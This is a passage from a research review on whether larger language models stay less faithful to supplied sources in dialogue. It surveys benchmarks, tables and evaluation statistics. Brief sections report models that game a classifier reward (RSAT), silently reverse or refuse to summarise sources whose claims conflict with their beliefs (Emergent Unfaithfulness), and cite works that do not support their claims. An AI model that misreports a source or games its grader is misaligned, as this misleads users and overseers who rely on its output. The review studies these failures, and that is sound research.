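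Dziri and colleagues compared different model designs, not sizes, so their results show that the training data strongly affects faithfulness without showing why it would fall with size. The closest test of that comes from Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on FaithDial, one with 117 million parameters and one with 345 million, and tested both on three datasets with three decoding methods. A classifier trained on FaithDial's labels gave these shares of faithful replies:

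| Decoding | Model | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 117M | 66.0% | 43.2% | 12.1% |
| Beam search | 345M | 71.6% | 43.3% | 14.8% |
| Top-k sampling | 117M | 83.4% | 32.1% | 12.4% |
| Top-k sampling | 345M | 87.3% | 36.5% | 15.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 117M | 91.2% | 38.3% | 14.6% |
| Nucleus sampling | 345M | 93.8% | 43.4% | 17.0% |

The larger model was more faithful in all nine comparisons, though the gap was only 0.1 points on CMU-DoG with beam search. This is the opposite of the NVIDIA result and is what the training-data explanation predicts.

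This result isn't conclusive, because Wan and colleagues didn't train the same two models on the original replies, and the larger GPT-2 might have been more faithful whatever the training data. Both models are also smaller than the smallest one in the NVIDIA study, and a trend between 117 and 345 million parameters may not continue to 8.3 billion. Decoding also had a bigger effect than size. Switching the smaller model from beam search to nucleus sampling raised its FaithDial score by 25 points, while tripling the parameters added between 2.6 and 5.6 points.

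Tuning on corrected data can also make a model lose track of the conversation. *CHARP* (2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on FaithDial with the same model given three demonstrations instead. It reports that the tuned model lost track of the earlier conversation, while the prompted one almost never did. A tuned model can therefore score well on faithfulness partly by restating the source and ignoring the other speaker. Anyone who repeats the NVIDIA experiment with FaithDial should check for this at each model size.

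### What the classifier counts against a reply

Small talk and true additions can both lower the entailment score, and small talk has a large effect. Rashkin and colleagues found that 44% of the human training replies they analysed used first-person words such as "I" or "my". They labelled each training reply by whether it contained such words and put the label at the start of the model's input. When the model wrote new replies, they always gave it the "no first person" label. This change alone raised GPT-2's entailment score from 34.9% to 50.1%, and T5's from 44.4% to 65.1%.

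If avoiding the first person can add 15 to 20 points, a slightly chattier style could easily account for the 4 to 7 points a larger model lost in the NVIDIA study, even if the model stated no additional facts from memory. The study doesn't break down the unsupported replies, so it's unclear whether this happened.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It was a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, which contains general sentence pairs rather than conversations. Dziri and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind on dialogue while building FaithDial. It correctly classified 81.6% of their own labelled replies, but only 61.1% of those in BEGIN, another dialogue benchmark. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between two models. Mistakes that depend on style are more worrying because they can create one. For example, if larger models reword the source more freely and the classifier misses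 some of the rewordings, the larger models' scores will fall even though their replies are just as faithful.

Someone could check this by hand by marking each unsupported statement in a few hundred replies from each model as a personal remark, a true factual claim or a false one. More personal remarks from the larger models would suggest that they are imitating the training data. More factual claims would make memory a more likely cause, but not a certain one, because human wizards added facts too.

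### Sources that contradict the model's memory

Giving a model a source that contradicts what it memorised is a more direct test of whether it relies on memory. Most experiments of this kind use question answering, because it is easy to see which answer the model chose. Several had results similar to those of the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models were often worse at setting aside memorised text when the prompt required it. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and found that models with more parameters were more likely to give the original answer. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which also covers code generation, larger models stayed closer to what they had memorised.

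In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) studied Google's T5 and PaLM models, including PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In one example, they asked which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in and provided a passage edited to say the Rolling Stones. An ordinary T5 model still answered "Pink Floyd". The researchers found that larger models ignored contradictory passages more often.

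They also found that flawed training examples were part of the cause, which connects the two explanations. Question-answering datasets often pair a question with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. During fine-tuning, the model still has to produce the right answer, which it can only do from memory. It learns that passages are unreliable and then ignores even those that contain the answer.

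Something similar could happen with Wizard of Wikipedia. When a human reply includes a fact that isn't in the source, a model that already knows the fact can predict the reply better by using its memory. Larger models know more of these facts, so they would benefit more from relying on memory and might learn to do it more strongly. The training data and the model's memory would then make each other's effects worse, so they wouldn't be competing explanations. This is an inference from question answering, and no one has tested it in dialogue.

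Li and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two kinds of training example. In one, the passage contained a false answer and the model had to give that answer. In the other, the passage was irrelevant and the model had to answer as it would have without it. With both kinds, the model learned to follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones.

### Knowing more facts or holding on to them

Larger models could give more memorised answers simply because they have memorised more, not because they are more likely to repeat a given fact when a source contradicts it. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) separates these explanations. It tested InstructGPT models of different sizes on questions paired with passages that contradicted the usual answer. Across all the questions, larger models gave the memorised answer more often. But among the questions that each model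 could answer correctly without a passage, larger models generally gave the memorised answer less often, so their higher overall rate came from knowing more of the answers.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Over 47,000 prompts were about capitals, and smaller sets covered other subjects, such as who wrote a book or which sport an athlete plays.

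Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and reliance on memory was +0.53, where +1 would mean that a larger model always relied on memory more. The correlation was strongest for questions about authors and company founders (+0.81 each) and weakest for those about official languages (+0.43) and capitals (+0.48).

Differences in knowledge explain part of this pattern. Even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test. They had no remembered answer to give instead, so their following the prompt doesn't show that they favored it over memory. Most of the models knew the capitals and official languages, and size still had an effect on those questions, though a weaker one.

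Several things besides size affected how much a model relied on memory. Further training after pretraining made Qwen3 models 12.7 points less likely to give the memorised answer, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral 20.9 points more likely to give it. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. Replacing the one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage that supported it made all 31 models more likely to follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore doubt that reliance on memory is a stable property of a model. So two dialogue studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models just by presenting the source differently.

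### When models don't believe their input

The Fouilhé prompts didn't tell the models whether to trust the false statement. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models much clearer instructions. They had to turn lists of facts into sentences, using only those facts and keeping every date and number as given. Some lists were true, some contained false facts about real people and places, and some described invented people and places. The true facts came from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia articles, which models are less likely to have memorised.

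A language model, Kimi K3, rated each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input:

| Model group | True input | Invented input | False input | Drop from true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100B) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 0.02 |
| Medium (over 4B) | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 0.05 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 0.07 |

False input hardly affected the models, and it affected the largest ones least, even though they were best able to spot it. When asked to label the lists as true, false or fictional, the two large models were right 52% and 54% of the time. The three small ones scored between 33% and 36%, about what random guessing would give.

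The researchers also grouped the outputs by whether each model had labelled the input true or false. Large models scored 4.94 on input they had labelled true and 4.92 on input they had labelled false. The gap was wider for small models, which scored 3.88 and 3.44, but this group average is misleading because two of the three were more faithful to input they had labelled false.

Even the tiny overall drop of 0.05 points may not be real. Relative to human ratings, Kimi K3 favored outputs based on true input by more than that amount. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed a drop more than three times as large, but they matched human ratings much less closely. Kochelka and colleagues warn that a study using only that judge would have found a clear effect of disbelief where there is little or none.

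Models occasionally followed their memory instead of the source. Given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. But adding an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative barely changed the average score, which suggests that such cases were rare.

These results are evidence against the idea that larger models inevitably rely on their memory. They are weaker evidence about the NVIDIA study, whose models were much older and had learned from chatty human replies rather than from instructions. Writing out a list of facts also calls for less added material than a conversation does.

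### Adding remembered facts to a source

A model can follow its source on every point and still add things it remembers. Such additions are closer to what Xu and colleagues had in mind than contradictions are. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured them directly in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*. They broke 200 Wikipedia articles into short statements, gave nine models between 2 and 50 statements about a topic, and asked them to describe the topic based on "this information". They then split each answer into single statements, checked which ones the source supported, and attributed the rest to the model's memory.

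With 30 or more statements to work from, about a third of the average answer came from memory. Four of the models allow a rough comparison by size:

| Model | From memory, 10 statements given | From memory, 50 statements given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42% | 31% |

The larger Llama model added less from memory than the smaller one. Mixtral also added less than the smaller Mistral model when it had little source material, though the two differ in design as well as size. Storing more knowledge evidently doesn't force a model to add more. The larger models' additions were also more often correct when checked against Wikipedia, so an entailment score would understate how accurate their answers were.

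The wording of the request had a much larger effect than model size. When Tao and colleagues asked the models to use "the provided context only", the output contained almost nothing from memory. The input in the NVIDIA study contained the topic, the conversation and the source sentence, but no instruction to stay within the source. Its larger models may have departed further from the source only because nothing in the input or the training data discouraged it.

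## Whether larger models are more faithful to a source

Most newer comparisons contradict the decline that the NVIDIA researchers found. Within a model family, larger models usually stay closer to the source, though training often makes a bigger difference than size. In some families, larger models still do worse when a source conflicts with what they learned in training.

Some studies of model size measure only factuality, so they can't settle the question.

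### Factuality without a source

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave five models the start of a text and had them continue it with no source to work from. All five had learned from the same training text. The researchers counted how many of the names in each continuation were absent from the Wikipedia article on the topic, and had a classifier predict which continuations followed from Wikipedia. With greedy decoding and a true opening sentence, the results were:

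| Parameters | Names absent from the article | Continuations that follow from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 126M | 48.6% | 8.4% |
| 357M | 43.0% | 14.3% |
| 1.3B | 39.9% | 12.9% |
| 8.3B | 28.1% | 22.8% |
| 530B | 20.9% | 31.9% |

The middle three sizes match those in the NVIDIA dialogue study. From the smallest of these to the largest, the share of unsupported names fell by about a third here, while faithfulness declined in the dialogue study. This fits the idea that larger models add more correct facts from memory.

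Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, tested whether a model could replace a search engine. The model writes a short passage of background knowledge for a question or conversation, and LLaMA then uses that passage to write the answer or reply. The first model has no source, so this is also a test of factuality. One of the paper's scores measures how much the passage helps:

$$\text{helpfulness} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{generated}}}{L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

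Each $L$ is a loss that measures how poorly LLaMA predicts the correct answer after reading a passage. The numerator uses the generated passage, and the denominator is an average over randomly chosen, irrelevant passages. A score of 0.2 means the loss was a fifth lower with the generated passage than with the irrelevant ones, and a negative score means it was higher.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
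|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (7B, 33B, 65B) | 0.154 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M, 3B, 11B) | −0.162 | −0.155 | −0.146 |

Larger models did better within each model family, but the choice of family mattered far more. The 7B LLaMA wrote much more useful passages than the 11B FLAN-T5. Passages from larger models also led to more accurate final answers. But when Chen and colleagues scored the passages themselves for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness, the larger model didn't always score higher, especially when two models were close in size.

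One study concludes that neither a larger model nor few-shot prompting guarantees better knowledge. It compared model sizes only on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about dialogue.

Chen and colleagues tested few-shot prompting on Wizard of Wikipedia and found that it made the models' passages slightly less factual. The share that external evidence supported fell from 89.5% to 85.1% for LLaMA, from 88.5% to 85.8% for ChatGPT and from 77.9% to 76.5% for FLAN-T5. They attribute the drop to the fairly long passages in the demonstrations, which led the models to write more and make more mistakes. On Natural Questions, however, ChatGPT improved from 83.6% to 86.1%.

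Newer models show the same benefit of size for factuality. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), each question asks for a short overview of a randomly chosen subject, such as a person or painting, including three specific facts. Three of the comparisons are within a family:

| Model | Accuracy | Declined to answer | Wrong about the subject | Requested facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
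| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.1% | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 29.5% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 40.6% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

Accuracy includes partial credit for declining and an adjustment for difficulty. The "wrong about the subject" column leaves out questions the model declined, which is probably why GPT-5-mini looks slightly better than GPT-5 in that column. It declined half the questions, presumably the ones it knew least about.

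### Faithfulness within a family

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, scored the same models on both properties. Their factuality score averages tasks such as answering trivia questions from memory. Their faithfulness score averages tasks such as summarising an article, answering questions about a passage and following instructions. The table gives the gain in points from the smallest model to the largest:

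| Family | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125M to 2.7B | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Bloom, 560M to 7.1B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B to 13B | +3.6 | +2.1 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that faithfulness usually improves less because larger models store more knowledge and so rely less on their input. This may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. The two scores average different tasks with different measures, so a point on one isn't equal to a point on the other. Some of the faithfulness tasks are also only loosely related to faithfulness. Summaries, for example, are scored on word overlap with a human-written summary, and in the dialogue task the model judges whether a reply is faithful rather than writing one.

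GPT-Neo's smallest model did better than the larger ones on the instruction-following tasks, which include Memo Trap from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The larger models in a family can therefore be more faithful on average but do worse when the input calls for something other than memorised text.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found the biggest gain in faithfulness from size, in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. They combined five datasets of questions that need a paragraph-length answer, and made sure the supplied documents contained enough information to answer each one. A classifier checked every statement in the models' answers against the documents.

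| Model | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% |

The 23-point gap between the two Llama models probably overstates the effect of size. The 8B model's answers were also poor in other ways. On one dataset, their overlap with the reference answers was 16.5, compared with 49.2 for the 70B model and 53.1 for the 12B Mistral model. Huang and colleagues sampled answers with a fair amount of randomness, which may have hurt the 8B model more than the others. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was only 1.4 points, and mini was slightly ahead on one of the five datasets.

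### How much training adds

Hong and colleagues' results for Llama 2 make it possible to separate the effect of size from that of chat training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation:

| | Faithfulness, 7B | Faithfulness, 13B | Factuality, 7B | Factuality, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.9 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Chat model | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 44.6 |

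Going from 7B to 13B raised faithfulness by 1.8 points without chat training and 3.6 points with it. Chat training raised faithfulness by 0.8 points at 7B and 2.6 at 13B. In this small comparison, size helped a little more than chat training, and the two together helped most. Chat training raised factuality by 2.4 points at 7B but only 0.1 at 13B.

Faithfulness also depends on the kind of training. Hong and colleagues compared seven tuned models with their base versions and found that five were more faithful and two were less so. Three of the seven were tuned from the same Mistral 7B model, and their faithfulness scores ranged from 36.1 to 43.9, a spread nearly twice the largest gain from size on the leaderboard. One of these three, Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, gained 4.6 points on faithfulness and lost 4.7 on factuality.

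Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 in several ways to answer from documents. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the 7B model scored 73.0% for faithfulness, close to the 75.9% of a prompted Llama 3.1 70B. With their own method, RHIO, it scored 82.4%. RHIO switches off retrieval heads, the parts of a model that copy information from its input, to generate realistic unfaithful answers. It then trains the model on labelled faithful and unfaithful answers and steers it away from unfaithful ones when it writes.

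Using the 13B model instead added just 1.4 points with either method. With two other training methods, the larger model did worse:

| Training method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| RHIO | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| RECOMP, which summarises the documents first | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| Self-RAG, which has the model critique its own answers | 68.6% | 55.6% |

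The drop for Self-RAG is large, but the 13B model's answers also scored lower for overall quality on four of the five datasets. This looks more like a general problem with that model than a tendency to ignore its source.

A study of smaller models found an even larger effect of training. In *RSAT* (2026), Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells that supported each step. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, which taught it the format. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for being correct and for citing cells that supported the reasoning. A classifier scored faithfulness from 0 to 1:

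| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 |

Larger models were more faithful at both stages in both families. But the fully trained 1.5B Qwen model scored more than three times as high as the 7B one that had only learned the format. Part of this gain may not be real, because the same classifier provided both the reward and the final score, so the models could have learned to write text that scores well even when it isn't faithful to the source.

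Comparisons across model families also suggest that a small model can be faithful. On the German public-sector tasks in *MÖVE* (2026), models above 70 billion parameters averaged 0.81 for faithfulness, and those with 20 billion or fewer averaged 0.61. The small models ranged from 0.20 to 0.81, and the best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, matched the large models' average. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that uses a model small enough to run on a phone. When given the correct source text, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was about as faithful as a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gemma 3n, an earlier model for the same kind of device, contradicted or went beyond the text about twice as often as Gemma 4.

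### Grounded and multi-turn conversation

Few of these results come from dialogue, where a model has to follow both its source and the conversation. *CHARP* tests both together. In one example, a user mentions that their sister is a baker in France and later asks which other country would offer her good opportunities. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and Germany, so a good reply suggests Germany and leaves out France. In the easy version, the last message repeats that the sister works in France, while in the hard version the model has to get this from the earlier message.

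Human judges sorted the replies into correct ones and several kinds of error:

| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Added facts from outside the source, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 36% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, three demonstrations | 26% | 13% | 37% |
| ChatGPT, three demonstrations | 66% | 56% | 13% |
| Mixtral, three demonstrations | 71% | 64% | 14% |

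With the same number of demonstrations, the two larger models gave far more correct replies and added outside facts less than half as often. Their share of correct replies also fell less when they had to use the earlier conversation. The Llama model's share halved, while Mixtral's fell by only a tenth. But the three prompted models come from different families and were trained differently, so size may not be the main reason.

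The same paper compares sizes more closely by fine-tuning the base and large versions of GODEL, a dialogue model, on FaithDial. A classifier flagged 0.3% of replies from each as unfaithful, so size made no visible difference. But a rate that low left almost no room for improvement, and the classifier is questionable because it flagged 16% of the correct, human-written replies in *CHARP*.

The newest results within a family come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which tests conversations with three replies each. The questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and another model plays the user. Outside coding, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited work doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For coding, the test looks for invented packages and functions. These are the average hallucination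 rates without web search:

| Family | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, standard) | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 69.5% | | 61.9% |

The companies don't publish parameter counts, so the versions are only a rough guide to size. On average, each higher tier did better than the one below it. The only exception within the four subjects was medical guidelines, where GPT-5-mini (92.7%) and GPT-5 (92.8%) nearly tied. The rates are high because the questions are deliberately obscure. On LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, the rate was about 1% even without web browsing, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Fan and colleagues cite. All three companies have since released stronger models.

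Without web search, the model is given no source, so these results mainly measure factuality. Web search makes *HalluHard* closer to a test of faithfulness. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search cited a wrong or nonexistent work for 6.4% of its claims, but the cited work failed to support 51.6% of them. For Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Fan and colleagues ran the search test only on these top models, so it doesn't show whether smaller versions misreport their sources more often.

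Letting a model reason before answering reduces hallucination in some models but not others. In *HalluHard*, turning reasoning on lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed, at 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. Fan and colleagues note that more reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims, which leaves more room for mistakes.

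Two other benchmarks suggest that extra reasoning has little effect on hallucination once a model is already reasoning. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a controlled reference world, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and with it on high, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the rate further.

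### When the source contradicts the model

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) found a clear reversal in current model families. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short reports that were identical except for their main claim. One report in each pair made a claim that models generally accept, and the other made a conflicting one. Models summarised each report. To calculate the gap, the researchers took the share of faithful summaries for the reports with accepted claims and subtracted the share for the conflicting reports. A gap of zero means that a model is equally faithful to both kinds of report.

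| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 7.2 points | 26.1 points |
| OLMo 3, after preference training (7B, 32B) | 11.3 points | 24.7 points |
| Tulu 3, final version (8B, 70B) | 23.2 points | 31.4 points |

All the models were close to perfect on the reports they agreed with, so the larger ones weren't worse at summarising in general. The Llama 3.1 models are the same two sizes that Huang and colleagues tested, and in those tests the 70B model was much more faithful. So which size is more faithful seems to depend on what the source contains. With only two sizes per family, the trend could still be U-shaped.

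In this study, unfaithful behaviours include refusing to summarise a report, softening its claim and adding a correction, but a summary with a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful. The most worrying failure is reporting the opposite of what the source says without telling the reader, which is much harder for a user to notice than a refusal. After preference training, Tulu 3 70B did this for 46.9% of the conflicting reports on safety-related topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap, at 32.3 points, but on those topics it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

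Zahraei and colleagues could separate the effect of size from the effect of training because the developers of Tulu 3 released versions from each stage of training. The first stage is fine-tuning on example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning then produces the final version.

| Tulu 3 training stage | Gap, 8B | Gap, 70B |
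|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |
| DPO | 26.1 points | 31.2 points |
| Final version | 23.2 points | 31.4 points |

After fine-tuning, the larger Tulu model was slightly less affected by conflicting claims than the smaller one, and it became the more affected of the two only after DPO. In OLMo 3, size may have mattered even before DPO. Zahraei and colleagues followed four models through training and report gaps of up to 12.3 points after fine-tuning. Three of the models had gaps of 4.2, 5.0 and 6.3 points, so the 12.3-point gap appears to belong to the fourth, OLMo 3 32B. The 7B version had a gap of 5.0 points.

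The gap also varied widely by topic. When the researchers asked questions about the reports instead of requesting summaries, the average gap among open models was 30.6 points on safety-related topics, 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on matters of opinion. Many of the facts in the September 2026 study of false input were obscure, and few were likely to trigger safety training, which helps explain why that study found almost no effect in large models.

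When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the DPO training pairs to favour faithful summaries of conflicting reports, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Instructing models to be faithful was less reliable. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's faithfulness to conflicting reports by 17.2 points but made five of the 15 models tested less faithful. One reason is that the instruction also told models not to add their own knowledge or opinions. This discouraged the separate disclaimers that had let some models disagree openly while still reporting the source accurately. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test dialogue and leave open whether the same reversal occurs there.

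## How to compare two model sizes on a dialogue task

In nearly every comparison so far, the models differed in something besides size, usually their training. A cleaner experiment would give two sizes of one model family the same few-shot prompts, then compare their replies to the same conversations.

### Choosing the models

Pythia, a suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, offers some of the cleanest size comparisons because all ten models trained on the same data (*PolyPythias*, 2025). They are weak by current standards, so a newer family would give a more useful answer, but models in the same family may not share a training recipe. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the smaller chat models to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. The Qwen3 base models all went through the same three stages of pretraining,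 so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing the chat models does.

Chance can also affect the comparison. A model starts with random weights, so repeating a training run produces a slightly different model. *PolyPythias* provides ten runs at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Most larger models come from a single run, so a gap between two sizes could be due to chance. Repeating the comparison in a second model family would help rule this out. Adding a third size would show whether performance keeps falling or rises again.

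### Fixing the input and the decoding

Both models should get the same source text and the same demonstrations, with no more demonstrations than fit within the smaller of their two input limits.

A shared decoding setting can favour whichever model the researchers tuned it on, as may have happened with BlenderBot. It is safer to try several settings on both models, using conversations kept out of the main test. The main test can then compare the models with one shared setting, and again with the best setting for each. Replies also need the same minimum and maximum length, and a second run without those limits can show how much they matter.

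Generating several replies to each message and averaging their scores is a better way to make the scores steadier than lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour being tested. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

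### Varying the demonstrations

Comparing two model sizes takes more than one set of demonstrations in one order. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on classification and mathematics tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the demonstrations changed. Smaller models were usually a little less stable, but Llama 3 8B varied more than the 1B and 3B versions. The study didn't cover dialogue, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

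A two-point difference between model sizes could come entirely from the prompt. Both models should answer the same ten prompts, made from five sets of demonstrations in two orders each. The researcher can calculate the gap between the models for each prompt. If the larger model scores lower on nine of the ten, the demonstrations are unlikely to be the cause. If it scores lower on six and higher on four, the average gap is much weaker evidence that the larger model is worse.

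### Scoring the replies and checking the scores

Faithfulness, factuality and conversational quality need separate scores, because a model can gain on one and lose on another. Quality is the hardest of the three to define. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method in which people answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it ignores what the user just said or contradicts something the chatbot said earlier. The paper reports that these labels are more suitable than 1-to-5 ratings or pairwise comparisons for measuring separate aspects of a conversation.

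A language model can do much of the scoring, but people need to check a random sample. Agreement with people on that sample doesn't make the model's remaining scores safe to use as they are. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score had "substantial" agreement with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). But the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

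The human sample can correct this kind of bias. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average judge score} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge)}$$

where the first average covers every reply and the second covers only those that people checked. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model, on the same randomly chosen items for both models. Any tuning of the judge's instructions should use other data.

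This matters for model size because many judges favour long answers. In a simulated example from the same paper, a shorter writing style was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge rated it 0.08 points worse. With 15 human labels per style, the corrected difference was 1.43 points in favour of the shorter style. With so few labels, though, the correction reversed the judge's verdict in only about 63% of repeated simulations.

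Automatic scores also add less information than their number suggests. Suppose people check 50 of 1,000 replies and the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4. The effective number of human labels is then

$$\frac{50}{1 - 0.4\left(1 - \frac{50}{1000}\right)} \approx 81$$

so the 1,000 automatic scores are worth about 31 extra human labels. The choice of judge adds error too. In two applications, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53–70% too small when they ignored factors such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt. Using at least two judges and two wordings would show whether the result depends on them.

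### How many preference judgments are enough

Judges preferred the 2.7B BlenderBot to the 9.4B version 56% of the time. If they had no real preference, the standard error of that share would be $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent judgments. To be distinguishable from 50% at the two-sided 5% level, a 6-point gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 267$$

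With only 100 judgments, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time.

Planning for 267 judgments would still be risky. Even if the true preference is 56%, about half of all such experiments would find a smaller share and miss it. An 80% chance of detecting it requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44}}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

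A true preference of 53% would require about four times as many.

These figures assume that the judgments are independent, which they aren't if judges see the same conversations repeatedly. One dull conversation then counts against its model every time. If there are $c$ conversations per model, used equally often, and any two judgments that share a conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of judgments is roughly

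$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\rho\left(\frac{n}{c} - 1\right)}$$

With 100 conversations per model and a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative value), 267 judgments are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and 540 are equivalent to about 287. More judgments on the same conversations could never be equivalent to more than 500 independent ones, so the researchers would need to collect new conversations to reach the equivalent of 540.

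Li and colleagues designed ACUTE-EVAL to limit such problems. Judges never see the same pair of conversations twice, and each conversation appears only once if there are enough conversations. Each judge makes only a few comparisons, which the researchers found important for reproducing results. They also compared a model with itself and got close to an even split, a check that any new study could easily repeat.

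### Rare errors and replies from the same conversation

Factual errors are harder to compare because they are rare. Crowdworkers marked 3.3% of replies from the 3B BlenderBot 3 and 2.1% from the 175B version as factually incorrect, out of roughly 800 replies each. Using the average rate of 2.7%, the gap in standard errors is

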